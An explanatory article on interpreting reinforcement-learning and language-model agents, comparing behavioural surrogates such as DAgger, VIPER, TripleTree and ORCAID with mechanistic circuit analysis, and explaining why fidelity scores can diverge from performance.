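# Understanding or approximating a learned agent: the white-box and black-box approaches to interpretability

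## Two ways to explain a learned agent

A learned agent is a computer system that repeatedly observes a situation and chooses an action, which changes what it observes next. It acquires its rule for choosing actions through training rather than from a programmer. Examples include neural networks that play games and language models that browse websites or run code. Researchers explain such systems in two main ways. They can record what the agent does and fit a simpler model to that behaviour, or they can examine the agent's internals and work out how they produce its actions. Both approaches are called interpretability, so a success at one can easily be mistaken for a success at the other.

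### Agents, policies and returns

Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from a numerical score. For example, the agent might be a simulated mouse on a five-by-five board, with a piece of cheese on another square. The *state* is the situation at one moment, here the positions of the mouse and the cheese. An *action* is a move up, down, left or right. After each action the environment returns a number called the *reward*, such as 10 if the mouse has just reached the cheese and 0 otherwise. An *episode* runs from the starting position until the mouse reaches the cheese or time runs out. The *policy* is the rule that selects the mouse's action in each state. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) separates deterministic policies, which fix one action per state, from stochastic ones, which give each action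 a probability.

The *return* is the total reward the mouse collects over an episode. Taken literally, that total is 10 whether the mouse needs four moves or forty, so the usual definition shrinks later rewards by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. In the notation of Bewley (2020), in *Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box Agent?*, the return from time *t* is

$G(S_t) = \sum_{k} \gamma^k R_{t+k}$

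where the sum runs over the remaining steps of the episode. With γ = 0.9, cheese four moves away is worth 0.9⁴ × 10, or about 6.6, and a detour of two extra moves brings that down to about 5.3. Training looks for a policy with the highest expected return, and only the return counts. Two policies that reach the cheese equally fast score the same, whatever goes on inside them.

A board this small has 25 × 24 = 600 states, so one could write out the whole policy as a table and read it. Richer tasks have far too many states for a table, so a neural network is used instead. The network is a long calculation that uses many adjustable numbers, called weights, to turn a numerical description of the state into a probability for each action. Training repeatedly makes small changes to the weights to increase the return. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) puts it,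 people therefore choose how the network learns but not what it learns.

Anyone who holds the network can print every weight, but the weights are hard to interpret. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied a network that plays a larger version of the mouse game. The network has 3.5 million weights and other learned parameters, spread over 15 layers. Each is an exact but unlabeled number, and what a weight contributes depends on what the rest of the network does with the result. Examining one neuron at a time doesn't help much either, because a single neuron often responds to several concepts that have nothing obvious in common. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

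### A copy of the behaviour, or an account of the internals

Suppose that a network now steers the mouse on the small board. The behavioural approach records the network's move in many states, then fits a readable model to those records, such as a small decision tree, which is a flowchart of yes-or-no questions. The tree might move the mouse right if the cheese is in a column further right, otherwise up if the cheese is in a higher row, and so on. This simpler model is called a *surrogate*. Its *fidelity* is the share of states, over a stated set, in which it picks the same action as the network. A tree that agrees with the network in 570 of the 600 states has a fidelity of 95% over those states. This method doesn't involve looking inside the network, so it doesn't show whether the network compares columns before rows, as the tree does, or compares columns at all.

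The mechanistic approach starts with the activations, the intermediate numbers that each layer computes and passes on. Researchers run the network with the cheese on different squares and look for activations that change with the cheese's position. Any they find may carry the cheese's location to later layers, which turn it into a direction. To test this hypothesis by intervention, researchers leave the cheese at the bottom left, overwrite those activations with the values they take when the cheese is at the top right, and see where the mouse goes. If it heads for the top right, the activations help cause the move and don't merely accompany it. A fuller account would also identify which weights compute the location and which convert it into a move. The components that do this job together form a *circuit*.

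Mini and colleagues did something close to both with the maze network. During training, the cheese was always in the top-right region of a random maze. Afterwards, the experimenters put it anywhere in the maze. The agent sometimes went to the cheese, and sometimes passed the turning towards it and navigated competently to the top-right corner, where the cheese used to be. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation.

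To study the agent from the outside, Mini and colleagues took about 5,000 mazes with a fork where the agent had to choose between the cheese and the corner, and fitted a logistic regression (a weighted sum of features, converted into a probability) to predict its choice. The regression used three features: the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner, the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese, and the number of steps from the fork to the cheese. Its predictions were right 82.4% of the time on average. Always guessing "cheese" is right 71.4% of the time, so the three features remove a little over a third of the errors. Straight-line distance to the cheese helped to predict the choice even after allowing for walking distance, which suggests that seeing the cheese close by affects the agent's choice even when the path to it is long.

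To study the agent from the inside, the researchers looked at a point about halfway through the network, where 32,768 activations form 128 grids, or channels. They picked out by eye 11 channels whose activations tracked the cheese's location, then replaced those activations with ones from a different maze. The agent's most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the other maze had its cheese in a different place, and in 11% when the cheese was in the same place. Setting a single activation to a large positive value often sent the agent to the corresponding part of the maze, though this didn't work for some parts.

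Moving the real cheese still redirected the agent better than editing all 11 channels did, so the network must contain cheese-tracking machinery that the researchers had not found. The 11% also needs explaining, because channels that carried only the cheese's location would have given a figure near zero. The inside and outside results overlap very little. The regression predicts when the agent will go to the corner instead of the cheese, but it doesn't show how the network produces that behavior. Why the agent sometimes ignores the cheese's position also remains unexplained, even though the channels show where the network stores it.

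### Two meanings of "white box"

The term "white box" is confusing because two literatures use it differently. One usage goes back to the mathematician Norbert Wiener's 1961 preface to the second edition of *Cybernetics* (1948). There, a black box is a device that performs a definite operation on its input through a structure we may not know, and a white box is one we have built to a known plan. Wiener's white box is in effect a surrogate for the black one. He described feeding the same random noise to both and adjusting the white box until it did the same job, "even though its internal structure may be vastly different".

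Work on surrogates kept this sense. The trained network is the black box, and a small decision tree or list of rules is the white box. Bewley points out that people build these readable models for two purposes and tend to confuse them. Somebody who wants to replace the network should care about the return the readable model earns when it plays the game itself. Somebody who wants to understand the network uses the readable model to study it, and should care about how closely the two agree, including when the network makes mistakes.

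Auditors of AI systems use the terms differently. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) takes them from software testing and security, where they describe what the examiner can access. Black-box access lets the examiner send inputs and study the outputs. White-box access adds the weights, the activations, the gradients (how the output would change if an internal number changed slightly) and the ability to train the model further. Grey-box access falls between the two, for example by letting the examiner see the probabilities behind each output.

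*White-box* can describe a model that people can read or a person's access to a model's internals, and either can occur without the other. If the owner of a large network publishes its weights, everyone has white-box access to it, but the network is still unreadable. Users of a ten-line decision tree behind a web form have only black-box access, even though the tree itself is easy to read. From here on, *interpretable model* means a model that people can read, and *white-box* refers only to access.

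The kind of explanation an examiner can attempt also depends on their access to the agent. Fitting a surrogate requires only black-box access, while a mechanistic account needs white-box access or something close to it. Outside examiners of the most advanced commercial systems seldom have that much access. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), they often get only black-box access, and the developer decides how much. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) proposes three standard levels, from black-box access with minimal information to white-box access with comprehensive information.

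### Four things to ask of an account

A request to explain a learned agent can mean several things. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2017), a set of slides for a research programme at DARPA, the US defence research agency, lists questions a user might ask a system, including why it did something, when it fails and how to correct an error. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) defines understanding a network's decisions as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve other practical goals such as controlling it. We can split these requests into four demands, since an explanation can meet one and fail another.

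1. *Predict familiar behaviour.* Given a situation like those that went into building the account, does it yield the agent's action? For the mouse, one would hold back some recorded states and check the tree against them.
2. *Predict new behaviour.* Does the account still work after a distribution shift, when situations differ from those used to build or test it? If the cheese has always been in the top-right corner, "go to the cheese" and "go to the corner" predict the same moves. Put the cheese elsewhere and at least one of them fails.
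3. *Name the internal causes.* Does the account identify the parts of the network that produce the action, and the steps by which they do so? Interventions are the test. Changing a named part should have the effect that the account predicts.
4. *Allow targeted changes.* Can somebody use the account to alter one behaviour and leave the rest alone, for instance to stop the mouse heading for the empty corner without making it worse at reaching the cheese?

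A surrogate with high fidelity meets the demand for predicting familiar behaviour almost by construction. Whether it predicts new behaviour has to be tested, and it can't identify internal causes without further evidence. Mechanistic accounts aim to identify those causes, but they don't automatically meet the other three demands. Barez and colleagues warn that an intervention which changes a behaviour is much weaker evidence than a precise identification of the mechanism behind it. They also note that a mechanism which has passed causal tests may still give no reliable control.

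Not everyone needs all four. Barez and colleagues regard behavioural methods as essential for quick screening during development, because these methods are fast and need few resources. They think mechanistic work is worth the extra resources when the question is about something that may not show in the outputs, such as deception, or when someone wants assurance about inputs that haven't been tested.

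### From rule extraction to language-model agents

In the 1990s, researchers in a field called rule extraction tried to turn trained networks into rules that people could follow. Some worked from the internals, for instance by converting recurrent networks (networks with a running memory) into simple state machines. Others used only inputs and outputs. Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, queried a network as a black box and fitted a decision tree to its outputs. Explainable AI took up the same problem in the 2010s. DARPA's explainable AI programme ran from 2017 to 2021, and methods such as LIME and SHAP, which score how much each input feature mattered to a decision, came into wide use. LIME and SHAP were designed for classifiers, which sort inputs into categories, but a separate literature on agents soon followed. Saulières reviews more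 than 250 papers on explaining reinforcement-learning agents, including 34 that fit a surrogate to an existing policy, half of them using decision trees, and 54 that train an interpretable policy from the start.

Mechanistic interpretability took its modern form around 2020, when Chris Olah and colleagues began to describe image networks as features joined into circuits. Sharkey and colleagues see this as a shift from asking why a model made one particular decision to asking how it solves a whole class of problems. The work spread to language models, and by 2024 researchers could extract candidate features from models with billions of weights. Research on agents has lagged behind. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) now has a chapter on agents' mechanisms, but Aghzal, Geva and colleagues find in *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) that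 mechanistic studies of sequential decisions have been limited to toy environments or static settings. Many of the best-understood cases come from games, including a network that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban.

A language-model agent also has a policy, but its action depends on both what it currently sees and a history that grows with every step. Aghzal and colleagues studied one such agent, built on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on live websites. At each step they gave it a list of the actions available on the page, and in 32.6% of 2,071 steps it produced an action that was not on the list. They were better able to correct these invented actions than to explain what caused them. A simple classifier that read the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything, could often predict an invented action. Given one bad step and one good one, it ranked the bad one as riskier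 about 80% of the time. Pushing the activations along the direction the classifier had found corrected 85% of the invented actions and spoiled 7% of the valid ones, but the push lost much of its effect after a small change in how the prompt listed the actions. When they instead scaled up or down the components that looked responsible, the best of many combinations corrected only 8.9% of the invented actions.

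## How a readable copy of an agent is built

The obvious way to copy an agent is to fit a decision tree to a record of its states and actions, but the tree's mistakes can compound once it chooses the actions. Eventually it chooses an action that the agent would not have chosen, which can lead to states the agent never visited. The record doesn't cover those states, so the tree is more likely to make mistakes there too, and each one can take it further from its training data.

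### DAgger: training on the copy's own mistakes

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) shows how badly a copy's mistakes can compound. Suppose a copy disagrees with its teacher in a share ε of the states the teacher visits, and each step carries a penalty between 0 and 1. Over T steps, the copy's total penalty can exceed the teacher's by up to T²ε, and on some tasks the excess does grow that fast. With 1% disagreement over 100 steps, T²ε is 100, the highest total penalty possible in 100 steps. If mistakes didn't compound, the excess would be nearer Tε, or 1.

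Their remedy is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, which lets the copy make its mistakes during training. The first copy learns from the teacher's own runs. That copy then plays, and the teacher labels every state it reaches with the action the teacher would have taken there. The labelled states join the earlier ones, a new copy learns from the whole pool, and the cycle repeats for N rounds. In this way the pool comes to include the states that the copy's own errors lead to. The best of the resulting copies, $\hat\pi$, then satisfies

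$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\varepsilon_N + O(1)$

Here J is the total cost of a policy, $\pi^*$ is the teacher, and O(1) is an amount that doesn't grow with T. The term $\varepsilon_N$ is roughly the lowest rate of disagreement that any single policy of the chosen kind could achieve on the data from all N rounds. The factor u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the teacher takes over immediately afterwards. If the teacher can recover from any mistake within a few steps, u is small and the extra cost grows only in proportion to T, but if one mistake can ruin the rest of the episode, u can be as large as T and the bound again grows with T².

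### VIPER: weighting states by what a mistake would cost

Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, adapted DAgger to decision trees. Later authors still compare their own methods with the resulting algorithm, VIPER. It uses information that DAgger ignores, namely how much each mistake would cost. The Q-value of an action, Q(s, a), is the expected return from taking action a in state s and leaving the rest of the episode to the network. V(s) is the expected return when the network chooses this action as well. VIPER gives each state the weight

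$\tilde\ell(s) = V(s) - \min_a Q(s,a)$

which is the gap between the network's choice and the worst action available. For the mouse four moves from its cheese, a step in the wrong direction lowers the return from 6.56 to 5.31, so the state's weight is 1.25. If a wrong step ended the episode with nothing, the weight would be the full 6.56.

The algorithm then runs as follows.

1. Let the current tree play a number of episodes. In the first round, let the network play instead.
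2. Label each state along the way with the action the network would take there.
3. Add these labelled states to the pool from earlier rounds.
4. Draw a new training set from the pool, choosing each state with a probability proportional to its weight.
5. Fit a decision tree to that training set with CART, a standard method that grows a tree one yes-or-no question at a time.
6. Repeat, and at the end keep the tree that performs best in validation.

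For the Atari game Pong, Bastani and colleagues ran 80 rounds of ten episodes each. Their procedure, VIPER, doesn't use the network's weights, but it needs Q-values as well as actions. Some agents already compute Q-values. For agents that only produce action probabilities, VIPER uses the logarithm of the probability instead. In both cases the examiner needs a form of grey-box access and an environment where the unfinished copy can safely play badly.

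The bound for this weighted version of DAgger is

$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T\varepsilon_N + \tilde O(1)$

with high probability, given enough rounds. J is now the negative of the return, and $\tilde O(1)$ is again a remainder that hardly matters for long tasks. The factor u has gone, but only because $\varepsilon_N$ now counts each disagreement at its own potential cost. DAgger's bound in effect charges every disagreement at the price of the worst one. The new bound is therefore better when the copy makes its mistakes where they are cheap.

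Neither bound strictly covers decision trees, because both proofs require a convex loss (one with a bowl-shaped graph, so a learner can't get stuck in a false minimum) and a decision tree's loss isn't convex. Bastani and colleagues acknowledge this and call their tree-fitting step a heuristic, so the case for VIPER depends on how well its trees perform.

### When the copy that agrees most earns nothing

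Bastani and colleagues use a small decision problem, which works at any size, to show why counting disagreements can mislead. In one version, the agent has 30 steps to move along a corridor of 19 squares, numbered from −9 on the left to 9 on the right. It starts on square 0. A hatch in the floor of square −8 leads to a reward of 30, and square 9 holds a reward of 29.5. There are no other rewards, and the episode ends when the agent reaches a reward or either end of the corridor. The network plays perfectly, walking left to square −8 and then going down through the hatch.

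One crude copy always moves left. It makes ten moves, counting the one that leaves the corridor, and agrees with the network on nine of them. It disagrees only at the hatch, which it walks past, so it earns nothing. Another crude copy always moves right. It disagrees with the network on nine of its ten moves but earns 29.5.

Eight of those nine disagreements don't reduce the return, because there would still be time to turn round and reach the hatch. The ninth reduces it by half a point. The copy that always moves left disagrees only once, but that disagreement reduces the return by 30 points. If we score each move by V(s) minus the Q-value of the action the copy takes, the scores add up to exactly the return the copy loses. By this measure, the copy that always moves right does far better.

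VIPER's weights are cruder than this because they use the worst action instead of the one the copy actually takes. In the corridor, trying to go down anywhere except at the hatch ends the episode with no reward. As a result, 17 of the 19 squares have the same weight of 30, and these weights would still favour the copy that always moves left. The example is a good argument for considering how much reward each mistake loses, but it doesn't show that VIPER's weights capture this well enough.

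### Proofs about the trees

Bastani and colleagues wanted trees mainly because a computer can check them. Their clearest case is a toy version of Pong, in which a paddle at the bottom of the screen has to keep a ball in play against three walls. The network they trained survived for the full 250 steps, and so did the tree that VIPER extracted from it, which had 31 nodes, counting both questions and answers. The tree compares numbers with thresholds, and the ball moves in straight lines, so a set of linear inequalities can describe the tree and the game together. A solver called Z3 can search these inequalities for a losing start without trying the starting positions one by one. The claim to check was that any ball starting in the upper half of the screen always returns there within 40 steps, which would mean the tree never loses.

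Z3 found a counterexample, a starting state near the edge of the screen from which the paddle oscillates and can miss the ball, even though the tree's test score was perfect. Bastani and colleagues tried two separate repairs. One added a question at the top of the tree that selects a safer action in the problem region, and the other made the paddle slightly longer. After each repair, Z3 proved that the tree never loses, provided that the ball's vertical speed stays above a minimum. Each check took under five seconds.

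The second case is cart-pole, in which a moving cart has to keep a pole upright. A tree with one question and two answers achieved a perfect score. Bastani and colleagues used Z3 to prove that this tree keeps the pole up for the first ten time steps, under a linear approximation of the physics. They also wanted to prove stability, meaning that the system settles back to its target after a small disturbance. Neither the tree nor the network was stable, because the score only rewarded keeping the pole from falling. They therefore extracted another readable tree and proved that it was stable, but they copied it from a classical controller rather than from the network.

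They had no equations for Atari Pong, so they couldn't prove that the tree never loses. The network played from the screen image, whereas the tree received seven numbers describing the ball and the paddle. With 769 nodes, the tree achieved a perfect score of 21. At five states, they calculated how far those numbers could change before the tree changed its action, which took under three seconds per state. They then trained a second network on the same seven numbers and ran Reluplex, a verifier for neural networks, on it. Reluplex took between 12 and 649 seconds for four of the states and hadn't finished the fifth after an hour.

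The tree has to be fairly small for any of this to work. Bastani and colleagues credit VIPER's weighting with keeping it small, since plain DAgger needed 7,967 nodes for the same perfect score. But in *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024) found that on the original Atari version of Pong, trees of equal size scored about the same on average with and without the weighting. They suggest several possible reasons, including inaccurate Q-values and the different kind of tree they used. The benefit of the weighting may well depend on such details.

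### Why a proof about the tree stops at the tree

Suppose Z3 has proved that the repaired toy-Pong tree never loses. The proof also covers the network only if the network chooses the same action as the tree in every state the tree can reach from the proof's starting states. Test games leave most of those states unvisited, however many are played, and one disagreement can put the ball on a path the proof does not cover.

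The tree's failures don't automatically carry over to the original network either. The tree lost from this start, but the network handled it correctly. Bastani and colleagues point out that they could not tell whether the network had other losing starts.

Checking that the copy agrees with the agent everywhere is hard even in an easier version of the problem, where the original model is a tree ensemble, a collection of decision trees that vote. In *Born-Again Tree Ensembles*, Vidal, Pacheco and Schiffer (2020) looked for the smallest single tree that gives the same answer as the ensemble on every possible input. Even checking whether a proposed tree does so is NP-hard, so no method can be fast on every instance unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. Comparing two single trees is easy, though, because one can go through their leaves (the end points that hold the answers), as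 Vidal and Ferry (2026) explain in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*.

The thresholds in an ensemble cut the space of inputs into boxes, and the ensemble's answer is constant inside each box. Exact copying is hard because there can be so many boxes. Ten features with nine thresholds each give 10¹⁰, and the copy could disagree with the ensemble in any of them. NP-hardness concerns the worst case, though, and Vidal and colleagues have built exact single-tree copies for many real datasets. They say exact agreement is typically out of reach for neural networks, which lack this simple structure. As a compromise, Vidal and Ferry describe requiring exact agreement only in a region of plausible inputs.

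None of this matters to somebody who replaces the network with the tree, since the proof then applies to the system in use. But that person may do better without imitation. Vos and Verwer (2023), in *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes*, found that a small tree trained by imitation wastes questions on states it never reaches when it plays. They instead searched directly for the tree with the highest return. On eight of 13 small tasks with fully known rules, seven questions were enough to come close to the best possible policy. Because these trees aren't copied from an agent, they can't be used to explain one.

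### Copies that record more than the next action

A VIPER tree maps a state to an action, but it doesn't show how well the agent can expect to do from that state or where it will go next. *TripleTree* (Bewley and Lawry, 2020) adds both. It also needs less access than VIPER, because it works from a log of states, actions and rewards and never has to query the agent.

An ordinary tree-growing method picks the question that most reduces the mixture of actions within each group of states. TripleTree scores each candidate question on three things at once:

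$Q^* = \theta_A \frac{Q_A}{I_A} + \theta_V \frac{Q_V}{I_V} + \theta_D \frac{Q_D}{I_D}$

The three Q terms (which aren't Q-values) measure how much the question reduces the spread of actions, values and changes in state from one step to the next. Value here means the return from a state onwards. Each I is the corresponding spread in the whole dataset, which puts the three terms on a common scale. The user sets the weights θ. Every leaf then holds a predicted action, value and direction of movement. The method also counts how often the agent moves from each leaf to every other, which gives a rough map of its routes.

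Bewley and Lawry first tried this on a simulated car on a straight road with a wall at each end. In one version, the tree showed an isolated patch of states in which the car accelerated even though it was about to hit a wall. The value predictions and the reward rule explain this, because the crash was already unavoidable and speed earned reward in the meantime.

They then logged 100,000 steps of an agent trained to land a spacecraft and grew a tree with 450 leaves. The landing task is symmetric between left and right, but the agent's behaviour was not. It collected more reward when it came in from the left. From the right it took a wider path and sometimes missed the landing zone, then had to shuffle along the ground into position. It also corrected a tilt to one side smoothly but overshot when correcting a tilt to the other. An action-only tree would have contained the same lopsided rules,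 but their effects would have been much harder to see. The tree doesn't show why the network developed this asymmetry.

### Rules for continuous actions

Many agents set a quantity, such as the torque on a joint, rather than choose from a short list of moves. A tree with one fixed answer per leaf needs many leaves to imitate a smoothly varying action. It also needs many questions if each one compares a single feature with a threshold, because it can then only approximate a slanted boundary with a series of steps. Kohler and colleagues found that such single-feature trees scored far below the networks they imitated on Atari games. Trees with 64 nodes that could also test the difference between two features, such as the distance between paddle and ball, matched or beat the networks on six of eight games.

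*ORCAID* (Lopez-Miguel, Eiter and colleagues, 2026) records the agent and groups the states it visits into clusters so that the most common ones don't dominate. It then computes the network's action at slightly perturbed versions of the cluster centres and builds a decision tree whose tests can combine several features. For a swinging pendulum, for example, one test is in effect whether 0.24 times a position coordinate plus 0.97 times the angular velocity is at least 0.60. Each leaf contains a linear formula for the action. The method merges neighbouring leaves when one formula fits both about as well as two separate ones, and a DAgger loop adds states in which the tree's action is far from the network's.

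The result can be very compact. In Mountain Car, a car has to rock back and forth in a valley to gain enough speed to climb out. ORCAID reduced one network's policy to two rules, which performed as well as the network. In one region the acceleration is 0.8x + 0.4, and everywhere else it is 0.6x − 0.5v − 0.9, where x is position and v is velocity, both rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The first formula is always positive and the second always negative, so the car accelerates one way in the first region and the opposite way everywhere else.

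Lopez-Miguel and colleagues compared ORCAID with two other methods on nine tasks. The first was ordinary trees, trained much as in VIPER but without Q-values. The second was Cubist, an older method that also puts linear formulas inside rules. Results for six of the tasks appear below. Size is the number of conditions and coefficients in the model, and return is given as a percentage of the network's return.

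| Task | ORCAID size | ORCAID return | Tree size | Tree return | Cubist size | Cubist return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 24 | 98% | 185 | 99% | 49 | 97% |
| Swimmer | 62 | 90% | 2,384 | 95% | 2,761 | 101% |
| Double pendulum | 146 | 103% | 4,147 | 5% | 1,595 | 69% |
| Lunar Lander | 316 | 90% | 4,099 | 39% | 1,161 | 88% |
| Hopper | 720 | 89% | 4,238 | 17% | 850 | 86% |
| Half Cheetah | 3,215 | 78% | 6,032 | 47% | 7,500 | 85% |

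ORCAID's models were the smallest of the three on all nine tasks. Measured by the average squared difference between the copy's action and the network's, they were more faithful than the ordinary tree on seven tasks but less faithful than Cubist's models on seven. ORCAID's model for the running robot Half Cheetah still had 3,215 parts, which a person could hardly read. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues asked six language models, rather than people, to rate readability, and these mostly preferred ORCAID.

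Lopez-Miguel and colleagues ran a more telling test of the rules by trying them on the original agent. Swimmer is a jointed body that propels itself by bending, and its task is symmetric, so a rule that works for a bend to one side should have a mirror image for the other. They mirrored rules from the copy and forced the original agent to follow them in the matching states. In the best case its return rose by 4.2%, which suggests that its network had not fully learned the symmetry. They used the copy only to form the hypothesis and tested it by measuring the agent's own return.

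The Hopper results show that how closely a copy's actions match the network's can be a poor measure of how well the copy performs. The ordinary tree's average error was only about a tenth higher than ORCAID's, but it achieved 17% of the network's return, compared with 89% for ORCAID.

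## What a fidelity score measures and what it hides

The Hopper copies show that a single agreement score can leave out much of what someone wants to know about a copy. Researchers ran into a version of this problem earlier, when they extracted rules from networks that classify cases.

### Zhou's dilemma

At that time researchers usually graded extracted rules on fidelity to the network, accuracy on the task, consistency between training runs and ease of reading, all at once. Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, pointed out that the first two can conflict. Let $f_N(x)$ be the network's answer to case x, $f_R(x)$ the answer the rules give, and $h(x)$ the correct answer. Over a set of test cases,

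$\text{fidelity} = 1 - \Pr[f_R(x) \neq f_N(x)]$

$\text{accuracy} = 1 - \Pr[f_R(x) \neq h(x)]$

Fidelity and accuracy conflict whenever the network is wrong, and only then. Rules that repeat the network's mistake gain fidelity and lose accuracy, and rules that correct it do the reverse. Where the network is right, the same answer improves both scores, so a poor copy can still get better on both. If the network errs in a share e of cases, fidelity and accuracy can add up to at most 2 − e. For a network that is wrong 10% of the time, a copy can't reach 100% on both, but it could reach 100% fidelity with 90% accuracy, or 95% on each.

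Fidelity alone also doesn't determine a copy's accuracy. A copy with 90% fidelity to that network disagrees with it in a tenth of cases. If those cases are exactly the network's mistakes and the copy corrects them all, the copy is 100% accurate. If the network was right in all of them, the copy is 80% accurate. Zhou notes that several groups found that their extracted rules did better on new cases than the network they came from. Perfect fidelity would have reduced the rules' accuracy to the network's.

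The same thing happens when the output is a quantity. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, fitted linear formulas to networks that predict numbers, and measured fidelity with a "linearity score":

$\lambda(f) = 1 - \frac{E[(f(x) - g(x))^2]}{\mathrm{Var}(f(x))}$

Here f is the network and g is the linear copy. A score of 1 means the copy reproduces the network's predictions exactly, and 0 means it does no better than always guessing the network's average prediction. Statisticians call this quantity R², and they can also use it to score any model against the true values. On medical insurance cost data, the copy's fidelity was 0.92. Against the true costs, the network scored 0.87, a linear formula fitted directly to the data scored 0.78, and the copy scored 0.67.

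Some shortfall is expected, because the direct fit is by definition the best linear formula for the data it was given. But a gap of 0.11 is oddly large. If both formulas were exact best fits to the same data, a gap that size would mean a simple linear correction could remove most of the network's remaining error, which is unlikely in a well-trained network. Part of the gap may come from how Eshbaugh fitted or tested the models.

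In a second, more telling experiment, on Californian house prices, Eshbaugh trained the network only on the middle 80% of incomes. In that range, the copy's typical error was well above the network's (0.72 against 0.52), but in the richest tenth it was smaller (0.84 against 0.93). The copy's fidelity was about 0.65 in both ranges, so the score did not reflect the network's worse performance in the richest tenth.

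### Six scores for a copy of an agent

An agent's accuracy can't be measured, because nobody has a list of correct actions to check against. Bewley uses the return instead, and finds that fidelity also has several measures, depending on which states one counts.

| Measure | What it compares | What a good score can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity on the agent's states | Actions, wherever the agent goes | What the copy does after its first mistake |
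| Fidelity on the copy's states | Actions, wherever the copy goes | Situations that only the agent gets into |
| Fidelity on chosen states | Actions, in states picked for a reason | Everything outside the selection |
| Return | Nothing; it is the copy's own score | Whether the copy plays like the agent at all |
| Difference in return | The two scores | Different ways of earning the same score |
| Difference in states and actions visited | How often each state-action pair comes up in play | Which of the remaining differences matter |

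A copy's fidelity on the states the agent visits can differ from its fidelity on the states the copy visits, because each action affects which states come next. Suppose an episode lasts 100 steps and, along the agent's path, the copy would choose a different action only at step 10. Its fidelity on the agent's states is 99%. When the copy plays, it takes that different action and spends the other 90 steps in states the agent never visits. If it picks the action the agent would in half of those, its fidelity on its own states is (9 + 45)/100, or 54%.

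Return can diverge from both, as in the corridor, where the copy that agreed most with the agent earned no return. Matching the agent's return is no safer as a goal, because a bad agent and a bad copy can fail equally often in entirely different ways.

The last measure in the table is the strictest. Bewley cites a result that only one policy can produce a given pattern of states and actions, so a copy that matches the agent's pattern perfectly has the same policy and gets a perfect score on every kind of fidelity. A small tree usually can't match the pattern perfectly, and a change that brings the two patterns closer without making them identical may still lower the fidelity or the return.

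The choice of states matters even when the copy never plays the game. *Explaining Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents In The Atari Domain through a Surrogate* (Sieusahai and Guzdial, 2021) fitted trees to agents in 13 Atari games. On runs held back from training, the tree agreed with its agent 99.5% of the time in Space Invaders and 99.0% in Seaquest. In a repeat of the experiment, the game emulator ignored the agent's chosen action a quarter of the time and repeated the previous one, and agreement fell to 65.3% in Space Invaders and 72.6% in Seaquest. Without that randomness, a new run of an Atari game may differ little from earlier ones, so the higher figures probably cover far fewer situations than they seem to.

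### How far 99% agreement goes

Fidelity is a rate per step, so even a 1% disagreement rate can add up over a long episode. If disagreements are independent, a copy with 99% fidelity has a 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%, chance of getting through 500 steps without any. At 99.9% fidelity, the chance is 61%. For a 99% chance of no disagreement in 500 steps, the copy would need a fidelity of about 99.998%. Establishing that with the usual 95% confidence would take about 150,000 independent test states without a single disagreement.

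Disagreements are rarely independent, which can make the copy more or less reliable over a whole episode. Suppose the copy disagrees with the agent in only one kind of situation, which comes up in one episode in 20 and lasts for 100 of its 500 steps. Fidelity is again 99%, but 95% of episodes contain no disagreement. But if the 99% was measured on states the agent visited, it no longer applies once the copy reaches other states, where disagreements may be much more frequent.

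A disagreement may also be harmless. The arithmetic gives the chance that the two policies diverge, but the effect of a divergence depends on whether the copy can recover.

### Where agreement and performance come apart

The best-known example comes from a traffic simulator. In *Modelling Agent Policies with Interpretable Imitation Learning*, Bewley, Lawry and Richards (2020) recorded 11 cars at a time on five small road layouts with junctions, where each car repeatedly chose one of five accelerations. They fitted a large decision tree to 125,000 of these choices, pruned it in stages, and used trees of different sizes to control the cars. According to Bewley's later account, the largest trees agreed with the original drivers more than 99.9% of the time on unseen data, but medium-sized trees were about twice as good at avoiding crashes. Bewley and colleagues suggest that smaller trees change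 a car's acceleration less often, so the cars move more smoothly.

The evidence is weaker than this summary suggests. The drivers were two hand-written controllers, not learned agents, and a "failure" could be either a collision or a standstill. Failures were also rare. For the controller that a tree could copy exactly, trees over a wide range of sizes averaged only one or two failures in 100 episodes of up to 1,000 steps each, so a twofold difference could be a single failure. The experiment does show that a closer copy doesn't necessarily drive better, but the exact ratio isn't very reliable.

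Two later studies found larger gaps with trained networks. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (Qian and Zhao, 2026) extended SILVER, which Li, Siddique and Cao had designed for simple tasks with two actions. The extended version first condenses the screen of an Atari game into 16 numbers. For each recorded state, it computes how much each number contributed to the agent's choice, and it sorts the states into as many clusters as there are actions. It then looks for one state on the border between each pair of clusters, records which action the agent would take there, and fits a readable model to those actions. Ms. Pac-Man has nine actions, which gives 36 border states, and Road Runner has 18, which gives 153.

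In Ms. Pac-Man, a logistic regression fitted in this way agreed with one agent in 82.9% of states but earned a low return. In Road Runner, a decision tree agreed with another agent in only 54.7% of states but scored slightly higher than the agent did. Because the games and agents differ, the comparison shows only that high agreement doesn't guarantee a high return, or vice versa.

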